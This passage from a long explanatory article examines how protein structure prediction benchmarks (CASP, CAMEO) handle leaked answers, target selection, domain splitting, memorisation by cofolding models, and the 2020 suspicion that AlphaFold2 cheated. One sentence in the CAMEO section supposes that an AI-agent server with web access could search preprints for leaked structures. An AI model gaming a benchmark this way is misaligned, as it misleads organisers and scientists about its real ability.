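A finished structure is also easier to leak than an unfinished one, because more people have seen it. CASP16 had fewer finished structures at the start. Kryshtafovych reported that the organisers usually have 40% to 50% of the structures by the time laboratories submit the targets, but in 2024 they had only about 20%. They had almost 80% by the beginning of August and received the last one on 15 September. Only three targets never got a structure, so CASP lost few targets by accepting unfinished structures.

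To fit within the hold, the organisers of CASP7 cut the time for human teams to about three weeks, while servers kept their 48 hours. Many entrants disliked having shorter deadlines and more targets. In a poll after the round, about half, probably mostly server developers, were happy with 100 or more targets, while the other half felt that three months was too short to give so many proteins proper attention. As a compromise, entrants agreed at their meeting that in the next round servers would get as many targets as possible and human teams would get only 50 to 60 of them.

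Short deadlines also put slow methods at a disadvantage, especially on difficult proteins that need a lot of computing. For some targets the organisers therefore set a "soft" deadline after three weeks and a later "hard" one. They encouraged teams to submit a model by the soft deadline, which they could replace until the hard one. If information about the target came out between the two dates, the assessors could still use the models from the first three weeks. In CASP7 the organisers needed this rule only once, for target T0295, which they would otherwise have had to cancel.

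The soft deadline works only when the organisers know roughly when the information came out. They can date a PDB release to the day, but not a private conversation. A team that waited for the hard deadline would also have no usable model if the answer leaked first. CASP17's target list still includes soft deadlines, but now for a different purpose. For tasks that require many models, submitting about two days early gives the organisers time to report formatting errors.

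The PDB's current eight-week hold allows much longer tests. In CASP16, a complex that went through both stoichiometry stages and a final week with the MassiveFold models was open for 35 days. Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues note that the organisers withheld the stoichiometry only when the laboratory indicated there was enough time. This probably explains why ten of the 40 protein complexes skipped the stage in which it was withheld.

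The CASP7 figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra time raises the risk of leaks. Four of 104 targets leaked, and each was open for about 21 days, so the leak rate was 4 / (104 × 21), or about 0.18% per target per day. At that rate, about 6% of targets would leak over 35 days, compared with 4% over three weeks and less than 1% over four days. The estimate is crude, because some CASP7 targets stayed open longer and today's laboratories work under different terms. Still, it shows why the organisers cannot keep adding stages without losing more targets.

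### Confidentiality and its costs

The PDB can delay its own release of a structure, but it cannot stop a laboratory from posting a preprint. CASP's confidentiality terms are meant to prevent such early disclosure, but a competitor may publish first while the laboratory waits. In 2026 CASP also offered to keep the data confidential after the assessment. This should make it easier to recruit laboratories whose papers are far from ready, but outsiders cannot recalculate the scores for those targets until the laboratories publish.

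For CASP17, the organisers planned shorter deadlines for RNA and DNA because, as CASP explains, experimenters may obtain some of these structures very quickly. Of the 66 entries for these molecules on the target list, 40 were for servers only, and most of those were open for just two days. Human teams usually had about two weeks for the others. The list doesn't give a reason for each deadline, so secrecy may not have been the only consideration. We can't tell from the server-only targets whether an expert would have done better than the software. Even a two-day deadline would have been too long for M1370, which the organisers had to cancel after one day.

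A cancellation can come after teams have already done the work. The organisers withdrew R2453, a small RNA target, on 30 August, more than two weeks after the final deadline for predictions. Its structure had not leaked, but its sequence was wrong, so every team that attempted it had modelled the wrong molecule.

### CAMEO

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) avoids most of these negotiations by using the PDB's publication schedule. A research group led by Torsten Schwede, one of CASP's organisers, has run it since 2012. Every Saturday at 03:00 UTC, the PDB publishes the sequences of the structures it will release the following Wednesday. CAMEO sends some of these sequences to registered servers, which must return their models by 00:00 UTC on Wednesday, according to CAMEO's *General Workflow*. When the PDB releases the structures, CAMEO scores the models automatically.

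GDT_TS is poorly suited to automatic scoring because someone may first have to divide a flexible protein into evaluation units. CAMEO therefore favours scores that don't require overlaying the model on the experimental structure. Such a score can compare the distances between nearby atoms in the model with the same distances in the experimental structure. Most of these distances stay correct even if two parts of the model are at the wrong angle to each other.

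The main advantage of this schedule is the number of targets. *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)*, a 2021 paper on the service, reports 20 a week. At that rate, the service would test servers on about 2,000 proteins in the two years between CASP rounds, whereas CASP planned 50 to 100 targets for its 2026 season. Developers can see within a week whether a change to a program has helped. Because the targets are new each week, nobody can improve a score by resubmitting answers to old ones.

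Many of CAMEO's targets are easier than CASP's, however, because CAMEO can choose only from what the PDB is about to release. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* describes a server that entered CAMEO in 2016. Over roughly two months, it counts 41 targets that CAMEO classed as hard, and it notes that some of those may have had distantly related templates. CAMEO ended its single-chain test in April 2025 and now tests whole complexes, including any RNA, DNA and small molecules. According to *Beyond Single Chains*, it accepts a complex even if every chain has a close relative in the PDB, as long as those chains have not appeared together before.

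CAMEO's window of less than four days also excludes most human teams and some programs, so it tests only what a program can do quickly and unaided. CASP gives people time to read about a protein, compare several models and run slow calculations. About 30 servers were taking part in CAMEO in 2016, fewer than in CASP, because many of CASP's servers were not fully automatic and could not handle so many targets.

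CAMEO predictors cannot look up the answers in the PDB, because predictions are due before the structures are released. CAMEO is less well protected against leaks through papers. CASP asks laboratories to keep their structures confidential, but CAMEO uses whatever is in the week's release, and some of those structures may already have appeared in a preprint. A developer would have little time to look up 20 proteins by hand, but a server built around an AI agent with web access could search for them automatically.

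### The effect of an undetected leak

Suppose a method's real average is 60 on GDT_TS, and its developers unknowingly use leaked structures for five of a round's 60 targets. If the method scores 95 on each of the five and averages 60 on the other 55, its reported average is

(55 × 60 + 5 × 95) / 60 = 62.9

The increase equals the share of targets that leaked multiplied by the difference between the score on those targets and the real average. Here that is 5/60 × 35, or 2.9 points. An increase of this size could be mistaken for modest progress since the previous round, but it would not make a mediocre method look excellent.

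A leak that raises one target's score by 35 points adds only 0.6 points to the reported average in a category with 60 targets. In a category with eight, it adds 4.4 points, raising the average from 60 to 64.4. One leak in the small category therefore inflates the average more than five in the large one. CASP has often had categories of this size. The first refinement test, in CASP7, had eight targets. CASP16 had eight antibody targets, nine RNA complexes, and eight proteins with small molecules attached, not counting the sets that drug companies supplied.

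A leak's effect on rankings depends on who receives the information. If a structure becomes public and every team uses it, all their scores rise. Because z-scores are relative to each target's average, the order of the teams may hardly change, but the field will look more advanced than it is. If only one team has the structure, that team gains on all the others. On a target where the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a score of 95 gives a z-score of 3.5. Compared with an average score on that target, this raises the team's mean z-score by 0.44 in a category of eight targets, but by only 0.06 in a category of 60.

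Assessors can limit the damage without knowing which target leaked. They can use the median score, which is less sensitive than the average to a few very high scores. They can also redraw the set of targets at random, as the CASP16 assessors did, to see whether a team's rank depends on one or two proteins, although this cannot distinguish a leaked answer from a real success. Comparing human teams with servers provides another check, because a structure that leaks in the second week, after the servers' deadline, can help only the human teams. If human teams do far better than the servers on one target but not on similar ones, the organisers have a reason to look for an early release, though the teams may simply have known something useful about the protein.

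## How the choice of targets shapes what CASP measures

CASP's organisers can use only structures that a laboratory is about to finish and will keep secret for a few weeks, so the test covers whatever experimenters currently find interesting and feasible, not a random sample of proteins from nature. According to the list that Zhang and colleagues published, 17 of the 40 protein complexes in CASP16 contained a protein from a virus. A method that handles viral proteins badly therefore did worse in that round than it probably would for most users.

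### Where the targets come from

In the early rounds, the organisers asked crystallography and NMR groups for targets one at a time. Later, according to Moult and colleagues, structural genomics centres supplied more than half the targets in CASP6 and the vast majority in CASP7. The largest contributors were the Structural Genomics Consortium and the centres of the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), a US government programme. *Latest news from CASP7* (Ethan, 2006) relays a message from the organisers, who counted 43 targets after one month, as many as in the whole of CASP3 or CASP4.

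The larger supply had its own bias, because a centre that works in bulk has to favour proteins it can easily produce and crystallise. The CASP7 set was therefore probably short of floppy proteins, proteins embedded in membranes and large assemblies.

The US programme ended in 2015, and CASP describes its 2016 round as the first "post-PSI" experiment. Since then the organisers have again depended on many separate laboratories, which in CASP16 supplied fewer than two targets each on average. Many of these laboratories study assemblies, which affects even the category for single proteins. Yuan and colleagues list the 40 structures behind that category in CASP16, of which only 11 were stand-alone proteins. The assessors took the rest from complexes, where a chain often changes shape to fit its partner, so a score for a "single protein" now partly measures how well entrants predict complexes.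 In one bacterial defence complex, for example, most entrants modelled the structured regions of a protein correctly but got the loop that binds its partner wrong.

### Cutting proteins into evaluation units

After the predictions are in, the assessors must decide whether to score a protein's domains together or separately. Kryshtafovych and Rigden (2023), in *To split or not to split*, describe how they did this for CASP15, where 34 of the 77 single-chain targets had more than one domain. They started with domain boundaries proposed by three programs and adjusted these by comparison with known proteins. They then used the entrants' models to decide which domains to rejoin.

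For every submitted model, they plotted the weighted sum of two domains' separate GDT_TS scores against the GDT_TS of the domains scored together, then fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope below 1.2 meant that entrants had modelled the pair nearly as well as its parts, so the domains became one evaluation unit. A steeper slope meant that many entrants had modelled the parts well but put them together wrongly, so the domains stayed separate. In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) summarize the rule as keeping domains together where a majority of groups had captured their relative orientation. The procedure produced 112 evaluation units from 77 targets, but the assessors dropped three because the experimental data were too blurred.

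Suppose a protein has two domains of equal size, and every entrant scores 90 on each domain alone. Entrants who also get the angle between the domains right score 88 on the whole protein. The others score about 45, because an overlay of the predicted and real structures can match only one domain at a time.

| Entrants with the right angle | Slope | What the assessors score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
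| 60 of 100 | 1.17 | The whole protein | 71 |
| 40 of 100 | 1.30 | Each domain separately | 90 |

The average is higher when fewer entrants succeed, because the assessors have dropped the part of the question that most of them got wrong. The 40 entrants who found the right angle get no credit for it. Kryshtafovych and Rigden warn future assessors about the same effect over time. As more groups place domains correctly, the units get larger, which tends to lower the scores. This may already be happening. Kryshtafovych and Rigden count 55 whole targets among the 112 units in CASP15, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 42 among 54 in their overview of CASP16. Yuan and colleagues count 74 units in the main stage of CASP16, so the real shift may be smaller.

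CASP splits proteins into separately scored parts mainly because domains can move. Their relative position can depend on what the protein is binding, on its working state or on how the molecules pack in a crystal, so an experiment may record only one of several correct arrangements. In target T1121, a DNA-cutting protein with two identical chains, the angle between the two domains differed from one chain to the other, so no single angle could be the right answer. In CASP16, all but two of the boundaries between separately scored parts were probably flexible in this way. Kryshtafovych and Rigden write that newer scoring methods make splitting less necessary, but they kept it so that readers could compare rounds.

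The assessors made some decisions for reasons other than flexibility. In target T1125, one end of the chain threads through the other to form a single domain. Entrants could not model this circular arrangement, so the assessors scored the two ends separately. For three targets in which paired chains exchange segments, they scored the models against both the exchanged and unexchanged versions of the structure and used the higher scores. They also broke the slope rule to keep T1180 whole, because it fused two domains that were already well known and the angle between them was the only interesting thing to predict.

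These choices define part of the test after the predictions have been submitted. They also make the field look more capable than it is. Scores for the whole chain are a better measure of whether a program can assemble a large protein.

In the same round, the organisers also made the difficulty classes less dependent on the entrants' answers. Earlier assessors had sorted units into these classes partly by how well entrants did. For CASP15, Kryshtafovych and Rigden used only searches of the PDB, adding a score for the closest match in sequence to one for the closest match in structure, each out of 100. Units with a total below 70 went into the hardest class, which held about 35% of units, compared with 24% in CASP14 and 27% in CASP13. They suggest that AlphaFold2 may have caused some of this rise, because experimenters may be turning to unusual proteins that it still gets wrong.

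### Choosing what AlphaFold3 gets wrong

The organisers made that preference explicit for CASP17. In their call for targets, they told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a protein AlphaFold3 models well is probably not a suitable challenge, but "If it struggles, we want it." They particularly wanted antibodies bound to their targets, RNA and DNA without known relatives, molecules with several shapes, and very large proteins. They also acknowledged that this narrower focus makes good sets of targets harder to find.

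Choosing targets because one system fails on them distorts comparisons with that system. Suppose AlphaFold3 would succeed on 80 of 100 proteins that laboratories are solving, and a rival would succeed on 84, including 76 of AlphaFold3's successes and eight of its failures. The rival leads by four percentage points across all 100 proteins. On the 20 that AlphaFold3 fails, the rival scores 40% and AlphaFold3 scores zero. A test using only those 20 leaves out the four proteins on which only AlphaFold3 succeeds. It is good for finding methods that succeed where AlphaFold3 fails, but it cannot show which program a biologist should try first.

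Luck exaggerates the effect. AlphaFold3 starts each run from random numbers, so a laboratory may offer a protein as a target because one run happened to go wrong. An entrant who runs the same program a thousand times may then appear to have improved on it.

Selecting hard targets also makes it harder to tell whether the field is advancing. Suppose the best existing program fails on 20% of proteins, the organisers choose only from those, and new methods solve half of them, scoring 50%. Two years later the organisers choose from the remaining 10%, and new methods again solve half. The share of unsolved proteins has fallen from 20% to 5%, but the score is still 50%, so someone who saw only the scores would think progress had stalled.

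According to the call for targets, CASP16 suggested a plateau in some key areas, but scores can level off for different reasons. Scores for single proteins have stopped rising largely because the models are about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. For antibodies, the best group's average contact score fell slightly, from 0.50 in CASP15 to 0.47 in CASP16, but the targets had become much harder. The ColabFold baseline's score fell from 0.21 to 0.05 over the same rounds, and most groups now beat it.

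For other protein complexes, the apparent gain may partly reflect easier targets. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* notes that the large complexes were generally smaller than in the previous round, and Zhang and colleagues found that smaller complexes are easier to predict. After they matched targets by ColabFold score, the remaining gain was small enough to arise by chance 29% of the time. A second analysis, which resampled the CASP15 targets to match the difficulty of the CASP16 targets, supported real progress more strongly.

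Both analyses treat ColabFold as a constant, but the CASP16 version used newer databases and a retrained model. If those changes improved ColabFold, then a CASP16 target with the same ColabFold score as a CASP15 target was harder, and the comparison understates progress. Choosing CASP17 targets because AlphaFold3 fails on them creates a bigger problem. AlphaFold3 can't serve as a neutral baseline on those proteins, and ColabFold, which belongs to the same family of programs, will probably do badly on many of them too.

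The organisers have good reasons to accept these drawbacks. Their stated main goal for CASP17 is to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet delivered and where success would matter in practice. Easy targets contribute little to that goal. On most single-protein units in CASP16, nearly all groups produced good models and barely differed, so adding more such proteins would take up laboratories' and entrants' time without separating good methods from mediocre ones. If CASP scored a random sample of everything laboratories offered, as well as the hard set, results could still be compared between rounds, but everyone would have more work.

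### Secret answers to familiar questions

Entrants cannot look up a secret structure, but it may closely resemble published ones. The drug-binding sets in CASP16 are the clearest example. Most of the small molecules in CASP15 were natural molecules or metal ions, so for CASP16 the organisers asked drug companies for unpublished structures from real projects. Roche supplied complexes of three enzymes, and Idorsia supplied complexes of the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19. The Structural Genomics Consortium added one complex of the protein WDR55.

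A company developing a drug typically makes many variants of a promising compound and determines how each one sits in the same protein. The companies' structures were new, but the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already held related complexes and fragments of many of the compounds. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) scored this resemblance from 0 to 1 by multiplying the overlap between two bound molecules, in shape and chemistry, by the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins had in common. The closest known relative of each company structure scored between 0.3 and 0.9, compared with 0 for WDR55.

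The table shows the average accuracy, again on a scale from 0 to 1, of three methods in reproducing the contacts between drug and protein. ClusPro was the best entrant. After the event, the assessors ran AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1, an open program of similar design, using versions trained on data up to September 2021.

| Protein | Structures | AlphaFold3 | Boltz-1 | ClusPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chymase (Roche) | 17 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
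| Cathepsin G (Roche) | 2 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Autotaxin (Roche) | 189 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Viral main protease (Idorsia) | 20 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Average over structures | 228 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Average over proteins | 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Autotaxin makes up more than four-fifths of the set, so the overall result mostly reflects performance on one enzyme. Boltz-1 looks far worse than ClusPro when every structure counts equally, but almost as good when every protein counts equally. The protease scores of the two AI programs also include zeros for four compounds that bond chemically to the protein, which neither program handled. The set originally contained 25 protease structures, but the assessors learned after the conference that five had been public before the deadline.

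Gilson and colleagues expected the AI programs to do better on complexes with close relatives in the PDB, but found no such correlation. AlphaFold3 also placed the WDR55 compound almost perfectly, to within 0.48 Å. That success is evidence against the idea that AlphaFold3 only copies, but it involved just one novel protein. The other 228 structures all involved familiar proteins and had some known relative, so they could not show how a program performs without similar structures to draw on.

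Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues did test this on a much larger benchmark, in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026; preprint 2025). They assembled 2,600 complexes that the PDB released after September 2021 and ran AlphaFold3, Boltz-1 and two similar programs, Chai-1 and Protenix, all trained only on earlier structures. They counted a prediction as a success if the drug molecule lay within 2 Å of its true position on average and more than 80% of its contacts with the protein were accurate by the standard score. All four programs succeeded less often as the complexes became less like those in their training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, discussing the preprint in their CASP16 overview, say that performance "degrades dramatically for novel complexes".

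To check whether the novel complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the correct shape of each protein and had it place the molecule. It did about equally well on familiar and novel complexes, so the physics of the novel ones was no harder. The AI programs usually modelled the pocket well. AlphaFold3 got the pocket's shape right for 92% of systems, which suggests that the main difficulty was placing an unfamiliar molecule in it. On the most familiar complexes, a crude method that copied the position of the most similar known molecule came close to matching AlphaFold3.

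More training data did not solve the problem. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, so more of the test complexes had a close relative in its training set, but its results on the rest did not noticeably improve. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) examined Boltz-2 on three complexes in more detail and found a different pattern in each. In one, the correct position was so similar to a known one that memory and skill would have given the same answer. In another, Boltz-2 reached the correct position without moving towards those in its training set. In the third, it selected positions that resembled its training set, which affected its ability to predict the correct one. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which describes a separate benchmark, also finds that such programs have trouble with new binding positions,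 although they generally beat older methods.

Škrinjar and colleagues also show that a later release date does not guarantee novelty. Among structures released after the programs' training ended, 75% of the drug-like molecules had a similarity above 50 out of 100 to something in the training data. In PoseBusters, a benchmark that developers commonly use, the figure was 87%. Their own test is retrospective, since every structure was already public, but it gives more information about novel complexes than CASP16's prospective test could. A test of new problems has to measure how much each question differs from what the answerer has already seen, as well as hide the answer.

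The CASP16 scores on the company sets are still relevant to a chemist refining a known compound, because that work involves this kind of close variant. They are a poor guide for someone looking for a first compound against a new protein.

### Conclusions from a handful of targets

CASP's newer categories often have too few targets to settle the questions that matter most. In CASP16, for example, the group kozakovvajda succeeded on five of eight antibody targets. If those eight were a random sample, the group's true success rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 91%. It is also unclear how much the group's physics-based method contributed, since the group also used several versions of AlphaFold to generate and refine models.

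For CASP16, the organisers tried to assemble a larger and more representative set of molecules that each take more than one shape, and say they only partly succeeded. The assessors counted five partial successes among ten targets. Only one of the five included an accurate model of a previously unknown shape, and that protein, a pore called a porin, had distant relatives in the PDB with the same shape. All five had partial templates, so nobody could tell whether the programs had worked out the alternative shapes or adapted known ones. For the spike protein of an arenavirus, the organisers asked for an open and a closed form, but most models of both resembled the open one.

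The small number of membrane proteins in CASP has left the organisers' own statements about them in tension. In their call for CASP17 targets, the organisers list these proteins among the critical weaknesses of current methods. In their overview of CASP16, they report that entrants have recently modelled membrane proteins as accurately as other proteins, but this finding is based on 15 evaluation units from three rounds. With about five units per round, CASP could easily miss a moderate weakness.

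## The 2020 AlphaFold result and the suspicion of cheating

In the summer of 2020, the CASP14 assessors noticed that one entrant, known to them only as group 427, was far ahead of the others. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, and even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models were below 60. Lupas and colleagues, who were on the assessment team, write that nobody was prepared for this. Group 427 was DeepMind, entering with AlphaFold2. The first AlphaFold had come top in 2018, but it had produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. According to CASP's 2020 press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*, AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. At that level, the remaining differences from the measured structure are about the size of experimental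 errors.

The assessors could not tell from the scores how group 427 had got its answers, because a copied structure scores at least as well as an excellent prediction. At an online meeting of organisers and assessors in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said that either the group was "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

One or two early releases could not explain AlphaFold's lead on nearly every hard target. Alexander and colleagues count 39 groups of experimenters in 15 countries that supplied proteins for that round. A cheat would have needed help from many of them, or access to a place that collected their structures, such as the Prediction Center. That made cheating unlikely without ruling it out. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, offered a more direct check using a protein whose structure nobody knew.

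### Ten years of unusable data

The protein, Af1503, is a receptor in the cell membrane of the heat-loving microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. It passes signals from outside the cell to the inside. Lupas's group at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology had X-ray data on it by 2010, as Lupas told the CASP14 conference in *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503* (2020). The resolution was a coarse 3.5 Å (the median in the PDB is 2.2 Å), and for almost a decade the group could not determine the structure from the data.

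The obstacle was the phase problem. A crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves gives a map of where the electrons are, and so where the atoms are:

ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F_h| cos(2π h·x − φ_h)

Here ρ(x) is the density at point x, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and the sum runs over all the spots h. The brightness of a spot gives the strength of its wave, |F_h|, but the detector does not record the phase, φ_h, which fixes where the wave's crests fall. Two equally strong waves produce a peak where their crests meet and cancel where a crest meets a trough, so the same set of spots can fit very different maps.

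Experimenters can sometimes work out the phases from the signals of heavy atoms in the crystal. Lupas's group tried several experimental strategies, but the crystals were too erratic. The usual alternative is molecular replacement, which borrows phases from a model:

1. The crystallographer takes a model that should resemble the protein.
2. A program tries the model in many orientations and positions within the repeating unit, calculates the spots that each placement would produce and compares them with the measured ones.
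3. If one placement fits far better than the rest, the crystallographer combines the phases calculated from it with the measured strengths to make a first map.
4. The crystallographer corrects the model where it disagrees with the map, recalculates the phases and repeats the process.

A wrong model normally fails at step 2, because no placement reproduces thousands of measured brightnesses much better than chance. Crystallographers judge the fit by the log-likelihood gain, which measures how much more probable the data are given the placed model than given the same atoms scattered at random. A gain above 60 usually means the placement is right, though a lower value is enough for some kinds of crystal (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022, *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*).

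A roughly correct model is often not good enough to place a protein in a crystal. According to the review *AlphaFold two years on*, the method typically works well when the model's average error is less than 1.5 Å. McCoy and colleagues say that for data as coarse as 3 Å, the error must be less than 1 Å in a typical crystal. Lupas's group had already run into this limit. They knew the structure of the part of the receptor inside the cell and had worked out the fold of the outer, sensing part by NMR, but neither was enough to place the whole protein in the crystal.

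### What AlphaFold2's model unlocked

The organisers released the receptor as target T1100. AlphaFold2's best model scored 81.67 on GDT_TS, and the runner-up, from David Baker's group, scored 55.14. On the stricter GDT_HA, the scores were 63.88 and 34.51.

Lupas's colleague Marcus Hartmann then tried AlphaFold2's models on the old data. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that his first attempt, with a complete model, failed. The receptor is a pair of chains, but AlphaFold2 had modelled one chain alone, and the model did not quite fit the pair along its whole length. For the second attempt, Hartmann used only the sensing part and a short piece of the adjoining helices. The program placed this fragment with standard settings, and the rest of the protein became clearly traceable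 in the map.

This was better evidence than a high score on an ordinary target, because there was no finished structure to leak. Someone who broke into the laboratory's computers would have found only diffraction spots without phases and partial models that had already failed. Turning those into coordinates would have required a predicted structure about as good as AlphaFold2's, and anyone who could produce one would not have needed to cheat. The data were also about ten years old, so the prediction could not have influenced them. The protein came from people who wanted to know whether group 427 was honest, so DeepMind had no say in the choice of test.

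The gap in scores is weaker evidence than the unlocked data, because the experimenters built the reference structure starting from AlphaFold2's models. Any resemblance left over from those models would raise AlphaFold2's score, but the effect can't have been overwhelming, since the finished structure differs from the model in places. McCoy and colleagues found that the long helices were more bent in the crystal than in the model. The map also showed a metal ion, held by a loop, that AlphaFold2 had not predicted.

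It is also unclear how well T1100 distinguishes AlphaFold2 from its rivals. Lupas and colleagues call the other groups' models poor starting points for molecular replacement, but McCoy and colleagues report that several of them also worked. Success shows that a model is accurate enough to be placed in the crystal, and more than one entrant may have met that threshold.

T1100 was a single protein, so it could not by itself validate group 427's other answers. The organisers sent AlphaFold2's models to the laboratories working on seven unsolved targets, including T1100, which then solved four of the structures. The data for the other three seem to have been too poor.

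| Target | Protein | Before the models arrived | With AlphaFold2's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1100 | Af1503, a membrane receptor | Data but no phases | One part placed, the rest then traceable |
| T1058 | FoxB, a bacterial membrane protein involved in iron uptake | 60–70% of the backbone traced, then stuck for a year | Clear placement (gain of 324) and a complete structure |
| T1089 | Sia24, a bacterial enzyme | Placements with gains of up to 256 that proved hard to refine | Gain of 3,791 |
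| T1092–T1096 | Five chains of a viral enzyme that makes RNA | About 90% built by hand | Remaining regions filled in |

FoxB comes closest to repeating the T1100 result. Henning Tidow's group had tried more than 30 server models from the same CASP round, many with the correct overall fold, and none worked. The Sia24 group, by contrast, thought it would probably have solved its structure eventually without AlphaFold2.

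McCoy and colleagues later ran the same kind of trial on 34 crystal structures from CASP14. With AlphaFold2's models, they solved 31 and partly solved two more. The remaining one was a single long helix. While they were revising their paper, DeepMind published the method and its source code. Anyone could then try AlphaFold2 on new proteins, which left little basis for suspicion. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a larger trial by Terwilliger and colleagues, who took 215 recent structures that had been phased experimentally, which suggests that molecular replacement had failed for them. With AlphaFold models, it succeeded for 208.

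DeepMind disbanded the AlphaFold team in 2026. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Moult said the company had picked a problem on which it could show itself and the world "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

### When a prediction helps to produce the answer

*The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports that crystallographers can now routinely solve many structures with unedited predictions. This saves years of work, but a prediction may then have shaped the structure that assessors later use to score predictions.

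A map made with a model's phases tends to resemble the model, even where the model is wrong, and the crystallographer may take the resemblance as confirmation. This danger, called model bias, arises because a map depends more on the phases of the waves than on their strengths. Combining the strengths from one photograph with the phases from another, for example, gives an image that looks like the second photograph. McCoy and colleagues foresee that, with a good enough prediction, the data "need only verify the model" and could be poorer than publication would otherwise require. But poorer data increase the risk of model bias and are less likely to reveal a mistake.

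Crystallographers have several checks that do not rely on the model's phases alone. The most common uses data left out of refinement. Before adjusting the model, the crystallographer sets aside a random sample of the spots, often 5% to 10%. The disagreement between model and data is

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

where F_obs is the measured strength and F_calc the strength calculated from the model. R-free is the same quantity for the spots in the sample. Adjusting a model to fit noise lowers R but not R-free, because the noise in the unused spots is different. For one part of target T1030, R-free stayed above 0.50 after McCoy and colleagues had placed AlphaFold2's model, and the angle between two of its helices turned out to be wrong by 42 degrees. For a well-refined structure from the same round, T1070, R-free was 0.229.

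A second check is to leave out part of the model and see whether that part appears in the map anyway. Hartmann's successful attempt on T1100 worked like this, since the piece he placed lacked most of the receptor and bias towards that piece could not have produced the rest.

Some atoms also scatter X-rays in a distinctive way at certain wavelengths, which reveals their positions separately. Tidow's group used this to check FoxB, a protein that contains two iron-containing groups called haems. AlphaFold2's model lacked the haems, but the amino acids that hold them were in the right places.

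R-free is an average over the whole structure, so it can miss a small local error, as it did with T1070, part of a viral tail protein. Osnat Herzberg's group had solved the structure without using any prediction, but near one amino acid the map contained density that their structure did not explain. AlphaFold2 had put a rare kink at a different point in the chain. When the group moved the kink, 20 amino acids shifted by two positions and the unexplained density disappeared, so the group had a reason from the raw data to accept the correction.

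Similar corrections have come from cryo-electron microscopy, where the map does not normally depend on a predicted model but people still have to fit atoms into it. In *Cryo-EM targets in CASP14*, Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021) adjusted the best models to fit the maps and found that some regions then fitted them better than the reference structure did. In CASP16, comparison with predictions exposed clear errors in three supposedly solved structures, including a honeybee protein and the copying machinery of Borna virus.

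Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2025), in *Cryo-EM Analysis in CASP16*, developed a way to find such errors systematically. They cut each prediction into overlapping pieces of 11 amino acids, laid each piece over the corresponding part of the experimental structure and checked which fitted the map better. Usually a piece that disagreed with the experimental structure also fitted the map worse, which indicated that the prediction was wrong. In a few loops of the Borna virus protein, the prediction disagreed with the structure but fitted the map better. The prediction was wrong in many more places, so replacing the whole experimental structure with it would have made the structure worse. Mulvaney and colleagues do not expect errors of this size to change the overall rankings.

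This method needs a map sharp enough to show which of two shapes is correct. The map of target H1272, a large complex in which mutations cause muscular dystrophy, had an average resolution of only 6.47 Å. In its blurriest regions, the experimenters fitted AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 models into the map as rigid blocks. This was a sensible way to study the biology, but CASP would be comparing predictions with another prediction in those regions.

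Suppose experimenters fill in 40% of a structure this way, and half of what they fill in is wrong. An entrant who submits the AlphaFold model gets full marks for that 40%, while one who predicts the true shape loses marks on 20% of the protein. The test then rewards agreement with AlphaFold, on which most CASP16 entrants had built their methods, even though nothing has leaked and the assessors have been impartial. Mulvaney and colleagues ask laboratories to supply their raw maps so that assessors can at least see which parts of a structure the data support.

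### Twelve copies of one answer

T1100 also shows that agreement among entrants can mean little. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted essentially the same coordinates. One was tFold, a public server run by the Chinese technology company Tencent, and the other 11 had adopted its model, a few with minor changes. In Lupas's list of results, nine entries have identical scores of 54.83 on GDT_TS and 32.74 on GDT_HA.

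This was not necessarily misconduct. Some of the groups, such as ProQ3D and VoroMQA-select, were testing programs that judge existing models, so their task was to pick a good one. They picked well, since tFold was the best server on this target. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that tFold's model was better than the other servers' models, but it doesn't amount to 12 separate findings that the receptor has that shape. Someone who didn't know about the copying and went with the majority would have chosen tFold's model over one that scored 27 points higher.

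Copying caused a different problem in the refinement category, where entrants improve existing models. For seven proteins in CASP14, the organisers supplied two starting models, typically one from a server and one from AlphaFold2, without identifying their sources. Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, report that one group recognised the AlphaFold2 model as the better one and submitted it as its "refinement" of the other. They excluded these entries because recognising the better model did not show that the group could improve the worse one.

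Several answers from a single program can agree and still be wrong. McCoy and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's five models of a target were usually almost identical, even in regions where they differed from the true structure. Comparing the models therefore did not help to find the bad regions, so the team used AlphaFold2's own error estimates to decide what to cut.

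## CAFA: scoring predictions against discoveries made later

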